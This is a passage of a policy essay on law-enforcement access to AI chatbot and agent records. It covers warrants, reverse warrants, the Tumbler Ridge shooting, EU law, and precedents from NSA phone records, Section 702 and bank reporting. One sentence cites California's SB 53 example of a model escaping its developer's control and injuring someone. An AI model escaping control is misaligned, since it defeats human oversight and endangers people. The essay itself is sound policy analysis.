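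Conversations with a chatbot seem at least as private as a calendar, so under *Chatrie* the Constitution, as well as the act, probably requires police to get a warrant for them. No court had decided the point by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Whether police need a warrant for an agent's other records is less clear. Laperruque and Ringrose read the decision as depending on whether the data is sensitive and whether the user wanted the company to see or use it. Someone whose agent files an insurance claim wants the insurer to read it, so the insurer's copy resembles the bank records in *Miller*. Investigators may then be able to get some information from the insurer without a warrant, even though they would need one to get it from the AI company.

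### Searching for a user by prompt

Investigators normally use a warrant to get the records of a suspect they can name, but with a reverse warrant they give a company an event or a search term and require it to identify who matches. The first known reverse warrant for chatbot records dates from September 2025. Federal child exploitation investigators knew a suspect only by his online username, but he had told an undercover agent about a harmless question he had asked ChatGPT, about a meeting between Sherlock Holmes and a *Star Trek* character. The investigators used that question, another prompt and the replies to specify whose records they wanted. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet of data, according to Stanford CIS (2025).

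The prompts in that case were so odd that they probably matched one person. A warrant for everyone who asked how to get past a particular firewall would cover many innocent programmers. *Chatrie* did not settle what makes a reverse warrant valid, and Laperruque and Ringrose write that lower courts will have to work out how the decision applies to such searches.

Companies' choices about storage may matter more than these rulings. Pfefferkorn recalls that once Google began to comply with location warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google then moved the location records onto users' own devices and could no longer comply with such warrants. A cross-platform monitoring system would do the opposite by building the searchable index that a reverse warrant needs. Police could then ask one exchange about a prompt instead of five separate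 providers.

### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a provider may search its customers' conversations for its own reasons and, where the act allows, give the police what it finds. The amendment does apply if the company acts as the government's agent. To decide whether it did, courts look at how far officials encouraged or took part in the search and whether the company was pursuing its own purposes.

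The line is clearest in the law on child sexual abuse material. Providers must report any they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but they don't have to look for it. An appeals court upheld this arrangement in *United States v. Rosenow*, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in De Mello Barreto).

A private search can count as a government search even if the government did not order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test workers for drugs after certain incidents. The Supreme Court still treated those tests as government searches, because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing and showed that the government wanted the results. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing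 and Exploited Children, formally a private non-profit, was a governmental entity or agent.

The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose would come close to this line. It might have government funding, a contract to protect the public and sensors in AI companies' gateways, while the sharing act shields members from lawsuits. A court could well decide that the exchange was using those sensors to search on the government's behalf. Users would then have constitutional protection against the searches, and prosecutors might lose evidence. Monitoring that each company designs and runs for its own security carries much less of this risk.

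Police may generally look at what a private searcher has already seen, but they need a warrant to go further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court ruled against investigators who opened images that Google's software had matched to known ones but no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have been more permissive about such matches. A misuse score is far less certain than a match with a known image, so police who receive a conversation that a monitor flagged but no one has read would be wise to get a warrant before reading it.

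### Requests that companies report

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives American police the contents of conversations, and at least a subpoena for other data. The company tells users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. Pfefferkorn finds the policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, more ambiguous because it mentions subpoenas, court orders and warrants without specifying that conversations require a warrant.

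Government requests to OpenAI for user data are growing quickly. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, its report for late 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

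In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests, so it evidently does not accept every claim of an emergency. Anthropic reported no government requests of any kind for the first half of 2025. It believes agencies should approach its customers directly where possible.

Even 794 requests in six months is a small number for a service that more than a tenth of humanity uses every week. Over the same period, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the child-protection centre, about 159 for every request it received. A legal duty to report can produce far more disclosures than police demands do. The request figures also exclude users whom OpenAI refers to police on its own initiative, the kind of disclosure at issue in the Tumbler Ridge case.

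### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had detected her ChatGPT account the previous June, and that the company had banned it without telling the police. Employees had debated whether to refer her to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026). Seek Your Sounds reported that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which the company said her activity had not appeared to meet.

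Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second account. OpenAI found it only after the police had published her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Better linking of accounts within the company might have caught the second account. But the monitor had worked and people had read the result before the decision in June, so that decision was not a failure of detection. The known facts don't involve records from other companies.

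Within weeks OpenAI said that it had changed its rules and that under the new ones it would have sent the messages to police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April and 30 more in September (The New York Times, 2026). British Columbia sued on September 21. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral and its leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve its policing, mental-health care and gun laws. No court has tested the allegations, and none has ever applied a duty to warn police to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

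The public still cannot judge the June decision properly, because OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations. Colorado Lawyer argues that the Stored Communications Act probably bars AI companies from handing over chats in response to a civil subpoena, so such a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a company has something to hide. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a media report that the chatbot had also joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If accurate, the report is damning for the product, but it doesn't establish what the reviewers saw in June.

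Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June 2026. It would require companies to report their criteria and procedures for notifying police about users who may harm others, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). It would not require them to notify police. British Columbia had asked for such a duty, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the omission in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that in September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

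### The European position

European law has no third-party doctrine. The General Data Protection Regulation protects personal data regardless of who holds it, and a company needs a legal basis for each disclosure. The basis may be a duty under EU or national law, the protection of someone's life, or a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not outweigh. Under the regulation's recitals, reporting a possible crime to the authorities can be such an interest, but the wording covers individual cases or several cases about the same crime. That would support a report about one dangerous user much better than a continuous feed of everyone's activity.

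The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also limits lawmakers. Articles 7 and 8 protect private life and personal data, and Article 52 allows restrictions on these rights only if they are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The Court of Justice has applied this test to reject blanket retention of telephone records, and a law that required AI companies to store or scan every conversation would have to meet the same test.

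In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is one that stores information at a user's request.

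A court order from outside the EU doesn't by itself justify a transfer of personal data, and must normally be based on an international agreement. OpenAI serves most European users through an Irish company, which asks Irish police to provide a judicially authorised order and generally directs other governments to diplomatic or legal-assistance channels. Within the EU, the e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from August 2026, lets authorities in one country order data directly from certain providers in another.

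### Incident reports and reports about people

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require AI companies to report to the state, but the reports concern model failures rather than users' conduct. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. A useful report can describe the model, the failure and the harm without naming any customer.

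Neither law would have produced a warning in June 2025, even if it had been in force. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A user's description of violent plans to a properly functioning chatbot is not such an incident. Supporters of transparency laws can therefore oppose a duty to report users without contradicting themselves.

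### A duty to report dangerous users

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues for regulation because a private company weighed a threat to the public by its own standard, and nobody outside the company could review the decision. A legal duty would apply one standard to every company and remove the commercial reasons to stay silent. De Mello Barreto adds that a banned user can move to another provider, and that clear rules might protect privacy better than the present arrangement, in which a nervous company may hand over too much. A loose precedent is the duty California psychotherapists have had since 1976 to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens.

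Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, an AI provider judges hundreds of millions of strangers from text. If a service with 800 million users wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them each year, police would receive 8,000 false reports annually. Some would end with armed officers at the door of a novelist or a teenager with a dark sense of humour. OpenAI gave the distress of such visits as a reason to avoid over-enforcement. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, said that a reporting law is possible but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". The digital-rights group EFF warns that without privacy protections people would hold back from using AI to learn or seek help. This could deter someone frightened by their own violent thoughts from seeking help.

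A duty to report could also reduce safety. De Mello Barreto notes that a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to stop looking, or to move its models onto users' own devices. A duty to search would solve that problem, but in the United States it would probably make the company legally an agent of the government. If companies were fined for missed reports, their safest course would be to report everyone.

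These objections are strong against a duty triggered by suspicion or a monitor's score, but weaker against one that applies only when a trained person has read the conversation and concluded that someone is in real danger. Such a rule might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge, where the reviewers and the company's leaders allegedly disagreed about whether the danger was real, but it would have let a court or regulator examine the decision. De Mello Barreto suggests further limits, including deletion deadlines, independent oversight, and a ban on using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm. Companies should also publish how many users they refer and how often the police find a genuine threat, because without those numbers nobody can tell whether a threshold is too high or too low.

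## How the uses of telephone records grew

Between 2001 and 2015, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected and pooled records of most Americans' phone calls from several companies, hoping to find the contacts of a small number of terrorists. This program is probably the closest precedent for cross-platform monitoring of AI agents, and a leak and several official investigations have made its results unusually well known.

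### From one number to its contacts

President George W. Bush authorised the collection of telephone records in October 2001 without a court order. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, and then renewed its approval about every ninety days. The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

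The *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) gives the fullest description of the program. It was published by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism measures. Phone companies sent the NSA new records every day, showing which numbers were on each call, when it began and how long it lasted. The records did not include what was said, the customers' names or the cell towers they had used, although officials could find the name behind a number in a directory or with a subpoena. The NSA had to delete each record after five years unless a search had returned it.

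Analysts searched the records by contact chaining, which starts with one suspicious number, called the seed, and moves to the numbers it has been in contact with, then to those numbers' contacts. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist group named in the court's orders. Analysts could then go up to three steps from the seed without needing any suspicion about the people they reached.

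In the board's example, every phone number has 75 contacts that have not already come up, so each step reaches 75 times as many people as the one before. The last column of the table applies this to 300 seeds, roughly the number the NSA used in 2012.

| Steps from the seed | New numbers from one seed | New numbers from 300 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 22,500 |
| 2 | 75 × 75 = 5,625 | about 1.7 million |
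| 3 | 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 | about 127 million |

In 2012 the court let the NSA run these searches automatically for every approved seed and put the results in a database called the corporate store. The board estimated that the store would hold records involving more than 120 million numbers. Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without any suspicion about the number they looked up, and the court's orders did not require a log of those searches. The strict rule about seeds therefore did little to protect anyone whose records were already in the store.

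The true totals could be lower than in this example, because friends and colleagues share many contacts. But a bank's helpline has far more than 75 contacts, and a chain through one can reach much of a city in two steps. The NSA could remove such high-volume numbers, but figures from a later, narrower programme suggest that they remained a problem. That programme allowed only two steps, yet FCW, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the government obtained more than 434 million call records in 2018 by targeting just 11 people. Some of these records were duplicates, but the official count of different identifiers, mostly phone numbers, was about 19 million. At 75 contacts per person, two steps from 11 people would have led to only about 63,000.

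### What the records produced

The intelligence agencies gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board 12 cases in which they said the phone records had contributed to a success. The board sorted the cases by how the records had helped, and some fitted more than one category. In seven, the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, usually repeating what the FBI had found by other means. In five, they indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In four, they gave investigators quick leads when time was short, though none helped stop an attack.

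The programme arguably identified an unknown suspect in only one case. He had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation but was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The board knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot. It concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value" and should end. A majority also found the programme unlawful, partly because Section 215 covered only records relevant to an FBI investigation, and the records of a whole country's phone calls could not all be relevant.

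In theory, the programme had advantages over ordinary subpoenas. Suppose a suspect calls someone who seems unremarkable, and that person often calls a second suspect. A subpoena would normally show investigators only the first suspect's direct contacts, and they might never look further. A pooled database would show the connection at once. The board accepted this reasoning but found little evidence that the programme had made a difference in practice.

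President Barack Obama limited searches to two steps in January 2014, and Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Under the successor programme, companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court order for each target. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that this programme had cost more than $100 million and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information that was new to the FBI. After one, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

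The companies' records also contained errors, and the NSA received data it had no authority to hold. In 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained under the new law, but the problems came back. It suspended the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020. Requiring a court order for each target had made the programme easier to justify, but had not made the records much more useful. An exchange that pooled AI companies' logs could have similar problems with data quality, since each company designs its logs for its own purposes.

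### New purposes written into law

Function creep is sometimes lawful, as when a legislature adds a purpose or lets another agency use the data. In other cases, officials break the existing rules. Better enforcement can prevent these violations, but it cannot stop a legislature from permitting new uses.

The purpose of Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications from American companies, has widened. The law covers the content of messages as well as records about them. Until recently the court had approved its use for intelligence about foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. In April 2024 Congress extended the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international trade in drugs such as synthetic opioids and cocaine. ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, reports in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026)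 that in February 2025 the court refused the first application to use Section 702 for this purpose, because it wanted stricter wording in the rules on Americans' information. The court approved an amended version in April.

Congress made this change openly, and there is a reasonable public-health argument for it. But because Section 702 had already existed for 16 years, extending it to drug traffickers required only a new definition and a set of approved procedures. The number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025, though ODNI attributes such changes to many factors and does not say how many of the targets concerned drugs.

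The 2024 law also narrowed one use of Section 702 data. Before it, the FBI could run searches whose only purpose was to find evidence of a crime. It may now run such searches only to help prevent death or serious injury, or to meet a legal duty to preserve or hand over evidence in a court case. Searches for evidence in court cases rose from 113 to 1,081 in a year. Some of these duties exist to protect defendants, so the increase is not necessarily a bad sign.

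### Councils and regulators gain access

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 at first gave access to communications records mainly to the police, the intelligence agencies, customs and the tax authorities. In 2002 the government proposed adding local councils and many other bodies. It withdrew the plan after a public outcry, but Parliament approved a revised version the following year. Councils could find out who owned a number and which numbers it had called, but not where the phone had been. According to the official commissioner's report for 2008, 123 councils made 1,553 requests that year, about 0.3 percent of the 504,073 requests from all public authorities.

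The best-known British abuse involved covert observation, a different power in the same Act. In 2008 Poole council had officials follow a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled this unlawful in 2010. Ministers argued that councils had carried out surveillance before the Act, and that the Act had at least given them rules. Even so, from November 2012 councils needed a magistrate's approval, and they could use covert observation only for offences that carried at least six months in prison, with exceptions such as selling alcohol to children.

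In 2015 Australia required phone and internet companies to keep customers' communications records for two years. To reassure critics, Parliament also cut the number of bodies with access under the main surveillance law from about 80 to about 20. The remaining bodies authorised access to existing records about 296,000 times in 2018–19, according to the government's annual report.

However, the Telecommunications Act 1997 still allowed companies to disclose records when any other law required or authorised it. Councils and regulators that were not on the new list could therefore still get records if they had a general power to demand documents. An industry group gave the parliamentary intelligence committee the names of more than 80 bodies that had sought records this way, and in October 2020 the committee recommended closing this loophole. The shorter list had protected the public less than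 it appeared to, because nobody had checked which other laws gave access to the same records.

### Breaches of existing rules

The NSA broke the rules of its phone programme every day for more than two years. A computer system called the alert list compared incoming call records with nearly 18,000 numbers that interested analysts. Officials had approved fewer than 2,000 of these under the suspicion rule. The NSA had built the alert list before the court took over in 2006 and kept using it afterwards. When the Justice Department reported the problem in January 2009, the government said the NSA had thought the rule applied only to data already in its archive. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity".

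Other breaches seem to have been honest mistakes. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realising which database they were using. The NSA changed its software, but one analyst did not install the new version and made further improper searches. The NSA's director told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no evidence of bad faith and blamed the programme's size and technical complexity. Similar confusion would be at least as likely in a system that combined the logs of several AI companies.

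The FBI's misuse of Section 702 data affected identifiable Americans more directly. The government may not target Americans under Section 702, but it collects their messages when they write to foreigners who are targets. FBI staff can then search those messages, without a warrant, for an American's name, phone number or email address. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 racial justice protests and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

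The number of FBI searches for Americans has since fallen sharply. The figures for 2023 to 2025 are from ODNI, the 2022 figure is from the official fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), and the 2021 figure is from an earlier ODNI report.

| Twelve months to November | Search terms concerning Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
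| 2025 | 7,413 |

These are counts of different search terms, so one person's name, phone number and email address would count as three. If a batch of searches includes even one term about an American, the FBI counts the whole batch. By the FBI's original count, nearly two million of the 2021 searches related to one investigation of foreign hackers who had tried to break into critical infrastructure. Most of those searches were for possible victims rather than suspects.

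By far the largest fall in searches came before Congress passed the 2024 law. In 2021 the FBI changed its search systems so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data instead of getting it by default, and it began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The 2024 law made several of the FBI's new controls compulsory. According to the fact sheet, 98.9 percent of the reviewed searches followed the rules. If that rate applied to all 7,413 searches in the latest year, about 80 would have broken the rules.

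The table may not count every search. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described a filter in one FBI system that had let staff find particular people's messages without the search being recorded. Published counts are a useful check on an agency only if they include every way of looking someone up.

### The European retention rulings

After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive of 2006. It required phone and internet companies to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. Unlike the NSA's programme, the directive left the records with the companies, and the police requested the ones they needed.

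The directive's stated purpose was to fight serious crime, which each country could define for itself. In its 2011 evaluation, the European Commission found that eight countries had extended retention to all crimes, crime prevention or broad grounds of public security. Authorities across the EU were making more than two million requests a year. About 70 percent of the records they obtained were no more than three months old, and about 90 percent were no more than six months old. Most older records were therefore of little use to investigators, although police argued that they mattered in some of the most serious cases.

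On April 8, 2014, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* because it interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary. The Court accepted that the records could help investigators. But it found that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. The directive also lacked adequate rules on security and on how long companies should keep different kinds of data.

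Many countries kept their own retention laws, so further cases followed. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the Court ruled that national laws could not require general retention of everyone's records to fight crime. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) set out several exceptions, and a second case of the same name added another in 2024. The table shows what the two *La Quadrature* rulings allow governments to require.

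| Records | Purposes that can justify retention |
|---|---|
| Everyone's call and location records | A serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, for a limited period and subject to review |
| Call and location records of selected groups or places | Serious crime |
| Everyone's internet addresses | Serious crime; since 2024 also lesser offences, under strict conditions |
| Names of account holders | Any crime |

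The 2024 case was about a French agency that sends warnings to people who share films and music illegally. Copyright holders collect the internet addresses of suspected sharers, and the agency asks internet companies for the names behind them. The Court allowed this on April 30, even though copyright infringement is much less serious than the terrorism that had prompted the directive. It reasoned that an address linked only to a name reveals little about a person's life. Internet companies must therefore store addresses, names and other records in strictly separate systems, so that nobody can combine them into a profile. A court or independent body must also approve linking a person's name to the works they shared if doing so could reveal details of their private life, such as political views.

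This ruling allowed governments to use retained data for more purposes, but it also introduced a technical limit. Cross-platform monitoring would have trouble complying with that limit because it depends on combining records.

As of December 2026, no new EU-wide retention law is in force. The Commission said in June 2025 that it was working towards new rules, and Germany's governing parties have agreed to require companies to store internet addresses for three months. Until the EU adopts a replacement, national laws will continue to differ within the limits the Court has set.

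### The case for these powers

Two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from its recommendation to end the phone programme. Brand weighed what she saw as a small intrusion against the possible benefit in a future emergency. She argued that the programme's value lay in having the records ready, so a few years without an emergency could not prove it useless. Cook pointed out that people had looked at fewer than one in a million of the records. She also thought the board undervalued help that fell short of stopping an attack, such as showing investigators which leads to drop.

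Brand cited officials who believed the programme could have prevented the September 11 attacks. The majority disagreed, because the agencies already knew about the hijacker in question and could have obtained his phone records by ordinary means. Brand's broader argument is still fair, since terrorist attacks are rare and several years without a success are therefore weak evidence of how a system would perform in a crisis. But the same reasoning could justify keeping almost any collection of data indefinitely, and the successor programme's results made her argument less convincing.

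The case for Section 702 is much stronger. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's figure that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. This figure measures how much officials use the material, not what they achieve with it, but they never used the phone programme nearly as much. The oversight board also judged Section 702 valuable in a separate 2014 report. ODNI reports that 786 of the FBI's search terms for Americans in the latest year were intended mainly to protect the person concerned.

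Congress has nevertheless struggled to renew it. In April 2026 lawmakers agreed on a ten-day extension. Guariglia (2026) wrote in EFF's *Keep Pushing* that reformers wanted, at a minimum, to require the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages. On June 12, ABC News reported in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) that attempts at another temporary extension had failed, with opposition from both parties.

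Collection does not stop as soon as the law expires. As McDaniel explained, the surveillance court approves it each year, and companies must comply until the current approval runs out. Approvals last up to a year and the court issued the previous ones in March and April 2025, so those in force in June 2026 probably run until spring 2027, even if Congress does not renew the law. Some lawmakers feared that companies might go to court and stop cooperating in the meantime, though people on both sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail.

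### Which limits worked

People tend to find new uses for pooled or retained records because the expensive work of collecting them is already done. Vague legal wording makes this easier. The American government persuaded a court that everyone's call records were "relevant", and Australian regulators relied on a clause allowing disclosure under any other law. Secrecy also helped, since the surveillance court heard only from the government's lawyers when it approved the phone programme.

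Leaving the records with companies is not enough to prevent this. Brand warned in 2014 that if phone companies had to store records for the NSA, the data could become available for many purposes besides national security. Australia's experience suggests she was right. The more successful limits made misuse harder in practice or gave an outsider the power to stop it. The FBI's change of default settings preceded the largest fall in searches for Americans. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive although most governments wanted to keep it, and Britain's magistrates gave councils an outside check they had lacked.

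Expiry dates have a mixed record. They helped close the successor phone programme after its poor results had become public and the NSA had stopped using it. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but the deadlines gave critics a chance to win restrictions in 2024. An AI exchange with an expiry date would therefore also need published figures on its results, so that lawmakers could judge it.

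Telephone records are an imperfect guide to AI records. An AI provider has the full text of what its customers write, so misuse of its records could do more harm than misuse of call records. Phone records were also poor evidence of terrorism because the record of a call rarely reveals its purpose, whereas an agent's log may show the steps of a break-in. The low yield of the NSA's programmes is therefore weak evidence that monitoring agents would fail. The tests of stateful monitors are better evidence of whether it would work.

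Contact chaining also begins with a number that someone already suspects. A monitor that compares every new request with earlier ones has no such starting point. It works more like the NSA's alert list, which checked everyone's calls as they came in. An investigator could still use chaining on agents' records by starting from a known attacker's account and looking for other accounts that had contacted the same servers. But millions of innocent agents may use the same popular website or programming tool, so one step through such a site or tool could connect more people than three steps did in the board's example.

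## How bank reporting grew

American banks monitor their own customers under a public law and send the government reports about some of them, whereas the NSA collected telephone records in secret and searched them itself. A duty on AI companies to report dangerous users would work much the same way as bank reporting. Banks in several countries have also shared customer information with one another, which is the closest precedent for an exchange among AI providers.

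### What a bank reports

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes banks keep records and file reports that could help investigate crime and tax evasion. When a restaurant owner opens an account, for example, the bank must verify her identity, a duty that the USA PATRIOT Act added in 2001. If she deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank files a currency transaction report with her name, address and taxpayer number. It files the report even if it doesn't suspect her of anything, although it may exempt some business customers. Splitting the day's takings into several deposits doesn't avoid the report, because the bank has to add them up.

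A suspicious activity report, by contrast, depends on the bank's judgement. Congress authorised these confidential reports in 1992. A bank generally has to file one when it suspects that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves a crime, is meant to avoid the reporting rules, or has no lawful purpose. In practice, software picks out unusual transactions, and employees review them and report the ones they can't explain.

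The law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about her, and it protects the bank from lawsuits over the filing. The secrecy rule keeps banks from warning criminals, and the legal protection encourages banks to report. But a customer cannot correct a mistake in a report she doesn't know about.

The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Police forces, regulators and intelligence agencies that have signed an agreement with FinCEN can search its database without a warrant, because under *United States v. Miller* customers have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that nine federal agencies also had agreements to copy the data into their own systems. Until June 2024, FinCEN's policy was to keep cash reports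 available indefinitely.

### How inflation increased reporting

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that the same sum would have been about $72,880 in 2023, which means that prices had risen by a factor of 7.288:

$10,000 × 7.288 = $72,880

In the other direction, $10,000 in 2023 was worth only about as much as $1,372 in 1972:

$10,000 ÷ 7.288 ≈ $1,372

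The rule now covers cash payments about one-seventh as large, in real terms, as those it first covered, and no one had to vote for the expansion. GAO estimates that a $20,000 threshold would have cut filings by 65 percent, and that full adjustment for inflation would have cut them by at least 90 percent. The table uses these estimates to show how many cash reports banks and other businesses would have filed in the 2023 fiscal year with a higher threshold.

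| Threshold | Cash reports, fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|
| $10,000 (actual) | 20.9 million |
| $20,000 | about 7.3 million |
| About $73,000 (adjusted for inflation) | at most about 2.1 million |

Factors other than inflation also affected the number of filings. Filings rose by 62 percent between 2002 and 2023, partly because software got better at adding up a customer's transactions, though the shift from cash to cards probably slowed the increase. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. But an estimated 76 percent of the law enforcement agencies in GAO's survey thought a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime.

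The threshold also makes some innocent people look suspicious. Bank employees told GAO that customers who are uncomfortable giving personal details sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. Deliberately splitting a transaction to avoid a report is a federal crime called structuring, even if the money is lawful, and the bank must file a suspicious activity report. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, and these could include customers who only wanted privacy.

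A law that required monitoring of AI customers above a fixed amount of computing power or number of agent actions could expand in the same way. As AI gets cheaper, ordinary customers would pass a limit that only a few large ones once reached.

### How much the reports help

About 335,000 businesses and other filers send reports to the database, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Both main kinds of report have become slightly more common in recent years.

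| Fiscal year | Suspicious activity reports | Cash reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

Other counts of suspicious activity reports are lower because they leave out updates and corrections. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, reports just over 4.1 million for calendar year 2025 and estimates that updates and corrections add about 20 percent, which would bring the total close to FinCEN's.

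In the 2025 fiscal year, officials searched the data more than 63.9 million times. Only 2.52 million of these searches used FinCEN's own search tool, which is available to staff at 464 agencies. The other 96 percent went through the systems of federal agencies that have integrated the data, where FinCEN has the least direct oversight. GAO found that FinCEN did not track how agencies used the data they downloaded, although its agreements required them to keep logs.

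Of the 167 million cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5.4 percent through FinCEN's portal by the end of 2023. In that year, they opened fewer than 3 percent of these reports through either the portal or their own systems. They preferred recent reports, opening 5.7 percent within three years of filing. Of the oldest reports, available for nine years, they had opened 7.6 percent. Keeping cash reports longer evidently adds some value, but much less than the first few years do.

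These measures of use are imperfect. An investigator may read the important details on a results page without opening the report, while a bulk download counts as access even if nobody reads it. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 percent of agencies called cash reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. However, about 90 percent said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 percent said this would have been about as efficient. This is fairly strong evidence that the government could collect far fewer cash reports without losing much.

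Suspicious activity reports have a better record. About 11.7 percent of the criminal investigations that the IRS, the federal tax agency, opened in the 2025 fiscal year began with a bank report. FinCEN says that nearly nine in ten of these started from a suspicious activity report and about one in eleven from a cash report. It also says that bank reports were linked to 47.6 percent of active FBI investigations into drugs and organised crime, and to 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism. A link may mean only that a report named the suspect, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the share of investigations that began with a report.

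FinCEN's own survey is even weaker evidence. About nine in ten users said the data was valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful, and GAO had found earlier surveys unreliable. The clearest benefits in FinCEN's annual review come from a much narrower programme, which starts with reports from people and companies whose money has just been stolen. They reported losses of $362.6 million in the 2025 fiscal year. FinCEN and its foreign partners froze about half of that and returned $95.5 million to the victims.

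### How often a report draws a follow-up

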